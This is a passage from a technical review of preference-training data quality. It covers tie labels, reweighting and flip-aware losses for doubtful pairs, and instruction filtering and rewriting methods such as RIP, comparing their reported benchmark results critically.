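Some UltraFeedback pairs carry a label even though GPT-4 scored both responses equally. In one, two short answers both say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. DPO would nonetheless raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, add a third possible label, the tie. With u for the implicit margin, their model says

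$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(u-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(u-\alpha)-\sigma(-u-\alpha)$$

The constant α sets how large a difference must be to count. At the paper's value of 0.5, two equally good responses tie with probability 0.24, and each wins with probability 0.38. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the pair's label. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the margin u is zero, so training moves the margin towards zero and stops there.

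They trained Mistral-7B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of ties. The MT-Bench scores were:

| Share of ties | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO did better than DPO throughout, but its lead was largest when the data contained no ties. Much of the benefit here must come from TODO's other change, which requires a clear winner to lead by α. Replacing clear pairs with ties lowered both methods' scores. Ties looked more useful in data from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen the label. When 17% of those pairs were ties, TODO's MT-Bench score rose from 5.52 to 5.83, though DPO's rose too, from 5.50 to 5.71.

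A tie is the correct label when two responses are equally good, or when users split evenly between two readings of the prompt, as with the two Mercury essays. But if two proofs get equal scores only because the scorer could not find the flaw in one of them, labeling them a tie teaches the model to be indifferent between a correct proof and an incorrect one. Equal scores also miss many pairs that should be labeled ties, because, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found, an LLM judge usually picks a winner even when people are strongly split.

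Which ties are worth training on is a separate question. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build ties on purpose, by changing a feature of the chosen response that should not matter and labelling each version the winner half of the time. The loss on a tie with implicit margin m, averaged over the two labels, is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Its gradient is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero when the model prefers neither response and grows in magnitude with the size of the margin m. They therefore select the ties on which the model most strongly prefers one response.

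In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend the better of two hotels, as determined by price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, correlated positively with quality in the training data and negatively in the test data. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a similar task where safe answers contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

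This is good evidence that ties can undo a shortcut of the kind that trivial pairs encourage, but the method does not extend easily to doubtful pairs in ordinary data. Moya and colleagues know that their two responses are equally good because they constructed them that way. When a developer only suspects a tie, a large margin may come from a shortcut the model has learned or from a real difference in quality. If the difference is real, labeling the pair a tie would erase a correct preference.

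### Weakening the pair's pull on training

A gentler approach keeps every pair but gives doubtful ones less weight. In 2024, Houliston and colleagues proposed an early version, uncertainty-penalized DPO, which used an ensemble of models to estimate how uncertain each preference was and reduced the gradient on the uncertain ones.

γ-PO does without the ensemble. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own target for the implicit margin:

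$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(u_i-\gamma_i)$$

The target γᵢ is larger for pairs that the model already separates widely and smaller for pairs with a small or negative margin. A penalty keeps the targets close to a common starting value. Each pair's weight in the gradient is σ(γᵢ − uᵢ), so lowering the target lowers the weight.

They applied this to SimPO on four chat models. The average of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate rose in each case, by 2.1 points for Mistral-7B, 3.0 for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and 5.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B. (The 4.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative figure.)

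It is less clear whether these gains come from protection against doubtful labels. Sun and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random and retrained Mistral-7B. γ-PO led SimPO by 1.4 and 1.6 points, slightly less than the 2.1 points without added flips. If protection against wrong labels were the main benefit, the lead should have grown. The changes in weight also look too small to suppress the influence of many doubtful pairs. Mistral's targets ranged only from about 0.23 to 0.28, which at a margin of zero moves the weight from 0.56 to 0.57. For Llama they ranged from about 2.75 to 4.5, and a pair at a margin of zero keeps a weight of at least 0.94.

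γ-PO also takes a small margin as a sign of doubt, although it may only mean that the model has not learned the preference yet. A label that is wrong in a way the model agrees with gets a large margin and a higher target. Where several people have labelled each pair, their disagreement is a more direct signal. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, argue that training should not treat a pair that divided the annotators like one on which they all agreed.

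### Modelling the chance of a flip

Instead of treating doubt as a reason to learn less, a method can estimate how likely each label is to be reversed and correct for it. If p is the probability that the chosen response is truly preferred, and ε is the chance that something later flipped the label, the observed label has the probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). FA-DPO, by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, puts this into the loss:

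$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\big],\qquad p=\sigma(u)$$

Earlier methods such as cDPO and rDPO use one flip rate ε for the whole dataset. FA-DPO estimates a separate ε for each pair with a logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. It alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

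Differentiating the loss gives each pair the weight

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

| Implicit margin | DPO | FA-DPO, ε = 0.2 | FA-DPO, ε = 0.5 | FA-DPO, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.12 |

Even a modest estimated probability ε that a label is flipped changes the training a great deal. DPO gives the most weight to a pair that the model strongly ranks in the opposite order to its label, while FA-DPO with ε = 0.2 mostly ignores it. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above that FA-DPO trains on the reversed label.

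Xu and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in UltraFeedback. They measured how often the trained model's implicit rewards ranked clean test pairs correctly, and how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before preference training:

| Model and share of flipped labels | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
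| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 62.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell when 40% of the labels were flipped, but these flips were unusually easy to predict. They came from a logistic model of the same form as the one in FA-DPO, and the estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones and 0.95 with average response length. Real errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. The win rate did not improve on the original UltraFeedback labels, with no added flips.

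The method also depends on a reasonably good language model at the start, because an unexpected label could mean that either the label or the model is wrong. When Xu and colleagues skipped the initial stage that trains the flip estimator, accuracy on another dataset fell from 98.6% to 85.0%.

FA-DPO's features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so it uses the size of the length difference but not which response is longer. This is a problem when an automated scorer is biased towards length, because the scorer's labels would be unreliable only when the longer response wins. FA-DPO can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but it cannot restrict this to pairs where the longer response wins.

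FA-DPO also assumes that each pair had a true label before something flipped it. No such label exists for "Tell me about Mercury." At best, the method would estimate a flip probability of 0.5, which removes the pair from training, but the lengths and probabilities of two good essays don't show that the question was ambiguous. *RE-PO* similarly estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the pairs accordingly, and it also assumes that a correct label exists.

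### Training only on the chosen response

MixDPO, the method from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* described earlier, applies DPO only to pairs with a score gap of at least τ. On the rest, the model imitates the chosen response, with the loss

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})$$

where T is the number of tokens in the response. The rejected response plays no part.

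The gain for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2 came with a loss on Arena-Hard, but other models showed less of a trade-off. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 5.1% with DPO to 7.7%, while its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same (10.0% and 10.2%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 19.5% to 29.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Pang and colleagues also compared three ways of finishing the same training run: continuing with DPO on the doubtful pairs, stopping before them, and imitating their chosen responses. Imitation gave the best length-controlled win rate, partly because it counteracted DPO's tendency towards long answers.

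Raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 1 increases the number of imitated responses from 7,387 to 18,653 and lowers Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below that of ordinary DPO. Many pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1 probably have a useful order, which imitation discards.

MixDPO relies on the chosen response being worth copying even if its label is doubtful. This is safe when both responses are good, because a flipped label only means that the model copies the other good response. When both are poor, or when the scorer could not tell a correct proof from a flawed one, the model learns to write poor answers or flawed proofs. Screening by the mean score, as in the Alignment Data Map, could remove some of the poor pairs, but not the flawed proofs that the scorer rates highly. Imitation also helps little with the two Mercury essays. It no longer trains the model to treat the metal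 essay as worse, but it still trains the model to pick one reading and answer at length.

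## Does removing weak instructions improve the trained model?

If an instruction makes its pairs trivial or their labels unreliable, a developer can remove the instruction instead of handling each doubtful pair separately. Three research groups have tested this, and each found that a smaller set of instructions trained a better model, at least on chat benchmarks. The groups inferred which instructions were weak from the scores of the responses, not from reading the instructions, and those scores can be low or uneven even when nothing is wrong with the instruction.

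### How RIP chooses instructions

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, report the largest gains, with a method called Rejecting Instruction Preferences, or RIP:

1. The model writes many responses to each instruction, usually 64.
2. A reward model scores every response.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The instruction stays in the training set only if the rejected response scores well, is long enough and is not far behind the chosen one.

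The model then trains on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO. In the main experiment, each cut-off was the median for the dataset. If the three measures were unrelated, one instruction in eight would pass. In fact 4,538 of 20,000 did, or 23%, partly because a high-scoring rejected response leaves less room for a gap. (The paper's list of thresholds prints the gap rule as a minimum, but the text and the tests of each rule make clear that RIP keeps small gaps.)

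Yu and colleagues base the rules on two hypotheses. The first is that unclear or contradictory instructions lead to poor responses, so the worst of many responses will be especially poor. The second is that such instructions force the model to guess what the user wants, so its responses vary more. Yu and colleagues add the length rule because earlier studies had linked the length of responses, including rejected ones, to better results after training.

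Lee and colleagues found direct support for the first hypothesis. They graded 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions against a rubric and had a Llama-3-8B model answer each one several times. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher when the instruction was good. Poor instructions therefore tend to produce low scores, but a filter relies on the reverse, that low scores usually come from poor instructions.

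### Results against unfiltered data

The main test used WildChat, a collection of real messages from chatbot users that includes a good deal of nonsense and text without a question. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 of these instructions, or on the part that each filter kept:

| Instructions used | Number | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
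| None (before DPO) | – | 20.9% | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Those an LLM called useful | 4,299 | 45.5% | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Those an LLM rated highly | 15,963 | 47.4% | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Those whose two responses share many words | 9,904 | 49.0% | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |

Training on the instructions that RIP kept clearly beat training on all of them, but ordinary DPO on the full set had already produced most of the improvement over the original model. RIP's advantage over the other filters is large only on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, it leads two of the filters by 0.5 to 1.1 points, which could be chance because the 95% intervals extend roughly 2 points either way.

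In the paper's best-known result, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose on Arena-Hard from 67.5 before any DPO to 82.9 after DPO on instructions filtered with RIP. Training on all 40,000 instructions gave 70.5, so filtering accounts for 12.4 of the 15.4 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 54.3% with the unfiltered data and 67.7% with RIP.

The benefit was smaller when an LLM judge, rather than the reward model, scored the responses. With the judge's scores, RIP raised the 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 40.1% to 44.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 41.1 to 42.5.

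Yu and colleagues also tried filtering HelpSteer2, where each instruction comes with two responses from other models and human-assigned scores. Training on half of the 10,161 instructions instead of all of them raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.2% to 34.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 26.8 to 35.0. However, the best filter on this dataset used only the length of the rejected response, not the scores or the gap between them, so this result is evidence for filtering by length and not for the full method.

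### Which of the rules matter?

Yu and colleagues tested each rule separately on WildChat, using the average reward-model score of the trained model's answers to 470 validation instructions. The table shows the best cut-off they found for each measure:

| Instructions kept | Validation score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.1830 |
| Longest 75% of chosen responses | 0.1837 |
| Highest-scoring 75% of chosen responses | 0.1841 |
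| Smallest half of score gaps | 0.1854 |
| Longest 40% of rejected responses | 0.1859 |
| Highest-scoring 40% of rejected responses | 0.1880 |
| All three RIP rules | 0.1898 |

The quality of the rejected response mattered most, and the quality of the chosen one had little effect. The gap rule worked on its own but added little to the other two rules. Without the gap rule, RIP kept 6,762 instructions and reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.1%, compared with 57.8% for the full method. This result only weakly supports the idea that trivial pairs are the main problem, although a high minimum score for the rejected response already excludes many of them.

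Keeping small gaps seems to contradict the studies that found large gaps better for selecting pairs. Part of the explanation is that Yu and colleagues paired the best and worst of 64 responses, which are so far apart that even the smaller half of the gaps may be moderate. But small gaps also did slightly better than large ones in HelpSteer2, which has only two responses per instruction, so some of the conflict remains.

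A developer can also avoid very poor rejected responses without removing any instructions. When Yu and colleagues used the 25th-percentile response as the rejected one, instead of the lowest-scoring response, the 8B model scored 40.7 on Arena-Hard and 44.5 on WildBench, achieving more than half of RIP's gain on each benchmark. Its length-controlled win rate did not improve (48.2%). Yu and colleagues conclude that the instructions, not the pairing, were at fault, but the gains on Arena-Hard and WildBench suggest that both mattered.

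### What RIP removed

To see what kind of instructions RIP removes, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B rate WildChat instructions without seeing any responses. Both models gave a poor rating to 22.9% of the original instructions and to 8.9% of those that RIP kept. An earlier version of the paper used GPT-4 alone and reported that none of the kept instructions were rated poor. Yu and colleagues also counted an instruction as unsafe if a model refused it in any of several attempts. By this measure, RIP reduced the share of unsafe instructions from 12.3% to zero.

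RIP thus makes the dataset cleaner, but it also discards many acceptable instructions. If these shares hold for all 20,000 instructions, about 4,580 were poor and about 400 of those passed the filter. About 4,200 of the 15,462 instructions RIP removed were therefore poor, or 27%, which is only slightly higher than the 22.9% in the original data. Even after adding the roughly 2,450 unsafe instructions, more than half of those removed were neither poor nor unsafe by these measures, though some may have been mediocre.

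The examples in Yu and colleagues' appendix show the same mixture. Four groups that mostly failed the rules for rejected responses were:

- 804 fragments of film scripts with no request
- 279 passages of fiction, mostly with no request
- 646 requests for a very short reply to a message
- 466 requests for a comic story about a fictional character, which the model was reluctant to write in detail

The script fragments and fiction passages are malformed instructions, but the requests for short replies are clear. Many of these requests failed the length rule because the model replied briefly, as the user asked. The median length that a rejected response had to reach was 1,878, apparently in characters, or about 300 words. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" would almost never pass.

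The gap rule also removed groups of programming and software questions. Many were short and vague, such as "improve this code" followed by a program, or "alignment in excel vb.net". RIP kept a more specific question about an "access denied" error when uploading files to a server. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that instructions with large gaps are not necessarily low quality.

### Writing new instructions from the ones that pass

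Self-RIP extends the method to synthetic instructions. The model sees eight randomly chosen instructions that passed RIP and writes a new one in the same style. After removing near-duplicates, the developer applies the RIP filter again to the new instructions. Yu and colleagues compared this with Self-Instruct, which draws its examples from the unfiltered data:

| Source of the examples | RIP filter afterwards | Number | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
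|---|---|---|---|---|
| All WildChat | No | 20,000 | 49.1% | 38.5 |
| All WildChat | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3% | 40.9 |
| Instructions that passed RIP | No | 20,000 | 53.6% | 43.7 |
| Instructions that passed RIP | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2% | 42.1 |

Better examples helped on both benchmarks. The effect of the last filter is harder to believe. It removed only 6% of the instructions in the bottom row, yet the length-controlled win rate rose by 6.6 points while Arena-Hard fell by 1.6 and WildBench by 2.3. Variation between training runs probably explains some of these changes. RIP improved the length-controlled win rate in every setting, so the improvement is fairly certain to be real, though its size is unclear.

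### Removing difficult instructions

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a simpler filter in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, where "self-play" means that the model trains on its own responses. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback instruction, averaged the reward-model scores, and treated a low average as a sign that the instruction was difficult.

In practice, an instruction's average reward score carries information. A low average could be an artefact, because all of a reward model's scores for one instruction can shift up or down together without affecting its fit. But two reward models with different training data and loss functions ranked the instructions similarly (correlation 0.72), and the average scores placed instructions in the same quarter as GPT-4o's difficulty ratings more than 85% of the time.

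Xiao and colleagues trained three models on the hardest quarter of the instructions, and on equally large random samples of the other three-quarters. These are the length-controlled win rates, with the last column averaged over three samples:

| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10% | 24.23% | 29.53% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63% | 25.96% | 28.62% |
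| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75% | 34.31% | 34.76% |

Hard instructions improved all three models. Tulu improved clearly less with them than with easier instructions, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved about equally with either. Xiao and colleagues attribute this contrast to Llama's greater ability. The two models are the same size, so the difference in ability has to come from earlier training.

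Answer length may also have contributed. Before DPO, Tulu's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,115 characters, while Llama's averaged 1,972. Training on easier instructions lengthened Tulu's answers to 2,112 characters, while training on hard ones lengthened them only to 1,502. Some of what Tulu learned from easier instructions may have been to write fuller answers, which Llama already did. The length correction removes the advantage of length itself, but not the advantage of any useful detail in longer answers.

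Keeping only the easiest 30% of the instructions worked better than using all of them:

| Instructions used | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.37% | 38.8% | 29.24% | 21.2% |
| Random 30% | 33.48% | 34.1% | 27.88% | 20.2% |
| Easiest 30% | 38.89% | 40.1% | 31.43% | 23.1% |

The gain on AlpacaEval 2 persisted with two other reward models, at 3.1 and 2.5 points for Tulu. But Xiao and colleagues tried several cut-offs on AlpacaEval 2, found that 30% worked best, and suggest choosing the cut-off this way in practice. This favours the method on that benchmark, so Arena-Hard is a fairer test. The gains there were only 1.3 and 1.9 points.

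Two attempts to use the hard instructions failed. Training on easy instructions first and hard ones later gave Tulu 33.78%, slightly less than training in random order. Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve the chosen responses to the hardest instructions. Taking the best of 20 responses instead of the best of 5 gave 33.64% and 33.17% in two versions. Taking the chosen responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.41% in one version and 26.08% in the other.

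The experiments do not establish their conclusion that hard instructions work badly because of the model's own limits rather than poor chosen responses. If a model cannot solve a problem, the best of 20 attempts may be as wrong as the best of 5. The 70B model's responses were probably better, but using them meant that only the rejected responses were in the student's own style, which has harmed training in other experiments too.

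### Removing instructions with uneven scores

For each instruction, He and colleagues scored five responses from different models on their scale from 0 to 9 and computed the variance instead of the average. Models trained on instructions with a variance of at most 1.5 did better than those trained on higher-variance instructions, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. The researchers argue that low-variance instructions make the model learn fine distinctions, while high-variance ones let it rely on obvious errors.

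They also compared this with selecting instructions directly, keeping only those that two LLMs both gave top marks for clarity, specificity and coherence. The low-variance instructions did better by 2.2 points on average.

When He and colleagues added the variance rule to a dataset already filtered by their other rules, the gain shrank to 1.07 points. A developer would probably get a gain closer to this, because rules about score gaps and response quality already exclude some of the same pairs.

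Variance across models depends on which models write the responses. For example, if four responses score 7 and one scores 3.6, the average for Phi-3-mini, the variance is 1.85, which is above the limit for low variance. If the five models differ from one instruction to the next, a clear instruction can exceed that limit because a weak model answered it.

### Can the scores identify a bad instruction?

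Suppose each of these four instructions receives five responses, three with a score of 8 and two with a score of 4:

| Instruction | Why two responses score 4 | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about Mercury" | They describe the metal, and the scorer assumes the planet | Make the instruction clearer |
| "Derive the relativistic shift in Mercury's orbit" | The derivations contain errors | Keep the pair |
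| "Why does Mercury have almost no air?" | They are correct but short, and the scorer prefers long answers | Score the responses again |
| "Write a poem about Mercury" | The poems are worse | Keep the pair |

All four instructions have an average score of 6.4, a lowest score of 4, a gap of 4 and a variance of 3.84. A filter that uses only these numbers must treat the instructions identically, so it either removes two useful ones or keeps two doubtful ones. RIP's length rule might remove the question about air, but for the wrong reason. Scoring error alone can also produce these numbers, since the highest and lowest scores among 64 equally good responses can be far apart.

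The filters can also miss ambiguous instructions. If the model and the scorer both always take "Mercury" to mean the planet, every response may score 7 or 8. The instruction then passes all three filters because it has a high average, a small gap and a low variance, but training on it doesn't teach the model about the other reading.

The experiments suggest that the filters do more than remove unclear instructions. When Yu and colleagues and He and colleagues selected instructions by having LLMs read them, the results were usually worse than when they used the scores of the responses. If unclear wording were the main problem, having LLMs read the instructions should have worked about as well. LLMs may be poor at recognising unclear instructions, but the scores may also favour instructions that suit the model being trained.

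Yu and colleagues also filtered instructions for the 70B model using the 8B model's responses. This kept 18,184 instructions, close to the 17,725 kept using the 70B model's own responses. The Arena-Hard score was 76.7, halfway between 70.5 for unfiltered data and 82.9 for data filtered with the 70B model's responses. On WildBench, the choice of model made little difference. An unclear instruction is unclear whichever model answers it, so the difference on Arena-Hard suggests that part of the benefit comes from matching the data to the model. The 8B model's responses might also be a less accurate test of the same instructions.

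The most direct test would compare clear and unclear instructions whose responses have the same average score, score gap and length. None of the three groups did this, so their results support filtering by scores but don't show that ambiguity made the removed instructions less useful.

### The cost to difficult tasks

A model often gets low or uneven scores on tasks it has yet to learn, so these filters can remove the instructions most useful for learning those tasks. The evidence on this is mixed. After filtering with RIP, the 8B model scored higher on WildBench than with unfiltered data in every category, including mathematics and data analysis (36.6 against 32.2) and coding (41.4 against 37.1). The gains in these two categories were about as large as in creative writing.

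WildBench, however, uses an LLM judge with a checklist, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report tests with checkable answers. When Gao and colleagues removed difficult pairs, rather than whole instructions, accuracy on school mathematics fell by half while chat performance improved. A filter that keeps 23% or 30% of the instructions could also reduce mathematical accuracy without lowering AlpacaEval 2 scores.

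Removing every unsafe instruction has a similar drawback. Refusals tend to be short, so the length rule excludes them, and the model gets no examples of how to refuse well. Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering might make a model safer, but they did not test this.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that there is less reason to remove hard instructions as models improve. RIP nonetheless helped the 70B model more than the 8B model. Both findings may hold, because WildChat contains many fragments with no request, which even a stronger model cannot answer properly. UltraFeedback has fewer of these fragments, so its low-scoring instructions are more likely to be hard but answerable.

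Developers can also add instructions to a dataset instead of removing them. In *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Ye and colleagues (2025) generate new instructions from existing ones during training. Combining this with DPO raised Gemma-2-9B-it's Arena-Hard score from 51.6% to 60.1%, so gains of this size do not require a smaller dataset.

### Do the gains depend on the judges?

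Nearly all of these results come from LLM judges. A reward model with the same preferences as a judge will give high scores to the kinds of answers the judge prefers. Keeping the highest-scoring instructions may then train the language model mainly on requests that call for such answers, which could raise its win rate without improving it much elsewhere.

In Yu and colleagues' WildChat experiments, the same reward model scored the responses, supplied the numbers for the filter and measured performance on the validation set. The smaller gain with labels from an LLM judge suggests the choice of scorer matters. A bias shared by the scorer and the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because RIP also helped on HelpSteer2, where people scored the responses. The length rule used on HelpSteer2 could still favour instructions that call for the long, detailed answers LLM judges tend to prefer.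 On WildChat, however, the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 answers were shorter with RIP, averaging 2,048 characters compared with 2,134 without it.

Only He and colleagues compare results on tests that mostly have checkable answers. When they added the variance rule to their best dataset, scores rose on all three benchmarks that use LLM judges, by 2.1 points on Arena-Hard, 1.2 on WildBench and 0.19 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. On the Eurus tests, which cover coding, mathematics and reasoning, the score rose by 0.3 points, and on LiveBench it fell by 0.1. When they repeated the variance experiment with a different LLM scoring the responses, training on low-variance instructions again gave the best scores on every benchmark except Eurus.

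A match with the judges could explain this pattern, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. Preference training on chat data improves style and helpfulness more than mathematical ability, so selecting better chat instructions may have little effect on mathematics. Human ratings of models trained with and without the filter would help distinguish these explanations.

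## Can weak instructions be repaired instead of removed?

Filters such as RIP discard many usable requests along with the bad ones. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee and colleagues rewrite weak instructions instead, which keeps the dataset the same size. Other researchers leave the instructions unchanged and either tell the scorer what the user wanted or train the model to ask for clarification.

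### What a poor instruction does to the responses

Lee and colleagues sorted their 1,500 graded UltraFeedback instructions into three quality groups, and a reward model scored Llama-3-8B's responses. With 16 responses per instruction, the average rewards were:

| | Good instructions | Poor instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| Worst response | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| Difference | 0.058 | 0.065 |

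A poor instruction therefore gives DPO weaker chosen and rejected responses. Lee and colleagues argue that it also produces more trivial pairs, but the last row is only weak evidence for this, since the gap is just 12% wider. That row is the most reliable, because raising or lowering all the scores for an instruction by the same amount doesn't change the gap.

### How the rewriting works

For each instruction, the procedure has four steps:

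1. The model in training writes two responses, and ArmoRM, the reward model that Yu and colleagues also used, scores them.
2. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o grades the instruction from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and format consistency, with a short note on each.
3. GPT-4o uses the notes to rewrite the instruction, keeping the original intent.
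4. The model writes two new responses. The loop ends when both score at least 0.13 or after three rounds.

The higher-scoring response then becomes the chosen one. In one example, the original instruction was "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The model answered 2 cm in one response and 2.5 cm in the other, although the question gave it no way to know the length. GPT-4o rewrote this as a question about the typical length and purpose of the needles that vets use on monkeys' ears. Each rewrite costs about $0.0026.

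It is unclear how many instructions the loop rewrites. Lee and colleagues write that it rewrites about 30% of them at a threshold of 0.13, but also that only about the top 30% of the initial rewards reach that threshold. If the second statement is right, both responses reach it for at most about 30% of instructions, so the loop rewrites at least about 70%. The lower of the two responses' scores averaged 0.100 before rewriting and 0.114 after, both below the threshold, which also suggests the larger figure.

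### How much does rewriting help?

Lee and colleagues trained on 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Model and method | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 11.90% | 18.78% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 15.90% | 20.30% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.95% | 14.60% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 16.83% | 17.40% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, fine-tuned Llama as the rewriter | 17.59% | 19.00% |
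| Llama-3-8B, DPO, another reward model throughout | 16.56% | 17.20% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, another reward model for labels only | 11.71% | 13.86% |

Rewriting helped in every row, but the main result, a gain of 6.9 points, is much larger than the others. Its baseline is also lower than the 17.59% that the same model reached on original instructions in the fifth row, perhaps because that run used different instructions or training settings. Measured against 17.59%, the gain would be about one point.

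Much of the gain may also come from GPT-4o's general skill at writing instructions. Llama-3-8B reached 16.23% when GPT-4o rewrote the whole dataset once without the rubric, compared with 19.54% with the rubric. Rewriting without the rubric therefore accounts for 4.3 of the 7.6 points gained over the original data. Simple paraphrasing gave only 9.75%, so changing the wording alone is not enough.

The 19.54% is slightly higher than the 18.78% from the main procedure, which rewrote only the instructions with a low-scoring response, up to three times each. Rewriting only weak instructions may therefore save money but not produce a better model. It is also unclear whether weak instructions were the main problem, since GPT-4o may have improved the ordinary ones too. Rewriting only the instructions that passed the threshold would help answer this.

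The rubric scores provide little evidence that the rewrites worked by adding missing information. Lee and colleagues correlated the improvement on each criterion with the improvement in average reward. The correlation was −0.03 for completeness and −0.01 for specificity, the two criteria most related to missing information. Even the highest correlation, 0.09 for safety, explains less than 1% of the variation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores may not reflect everything the rubric measures.

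The gains were smaller in online training, where the model writes new responses and GPT-4o rewrites every instruction in each of three rounds. Length-controlled win rates rose by only 0.3 to 0.7 points across three methods. With one method, the ordinary win rate rose from 18.4% to 25.5% while the length-controlled rate rose only from 24.6% to 25.0%, which suggests that the answers mainly became longer. MT-Bench scores fell slightly with two of the methods. Some scores also fell after offline training. In one such case, the original model returned names from a news article in the requested format, while the model trained on rewritten instructions added unrequested categories.

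Lee and colleagues also tried medical data, where some tests have checkable answers. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 53.7% on MedQA and from 49.6% to 50.2% on MedMCQA, gains too small to mean much.

### Do the rewrites keep the user's request?

Human annotators compared 60 instructions with their rewrites. They judged that 88.4% of the rewrites kept the core task, including 21.7% that changed some constraints or the output format. Another 8.3% changed the task itself. For example, one rewrite turned a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew into an instruction to cut them safely with a knife.

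Smaller changes can also settle something that the user left open. GPT-4o changed "Create a sentence using five synonyms" to a request for five synonyms of "happy", a word the user hadn't specified, though the new version is easier to answer and score.

The check on the reward model was smaller still, with 30 instructions and their response pairs. ArmoRM's scores matched the majority view of three people in 76.7% of cases on whether to rewrite the instruction, and in 71.4% on which response was better. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement on rewriting could plausibly be from about 60% to nearly 90%.

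### Why did RIP do worse than no filter?

Lee and colleagues used RIP as a baseline and got 8.63%, well below the 11.90% from unfiltered data. The set-ups were very different:

| | Yu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 20,000 from WildChat | 32,000 from UltraFeedback |
| Model before DPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B, trained only to imitate answers |
| Responses per instruction | 64 | 2 |
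| Instructions left after RIP | 4,538 | Not reported |
| Win rate, unfiltered and with RIP | 48.4%, 57.8% | 11.9%, 8.6% |

With only two responses, the lower score is weak evidence of how badly the model might answer. This is probably not the whole explanation, because filtering also helped on HelpSteer2, which has two responses per instruction. However, people scored those responses, and the best filtering rule used only length. RIP also had less low-quality data to remove from UltraFeedback than from WildChat.

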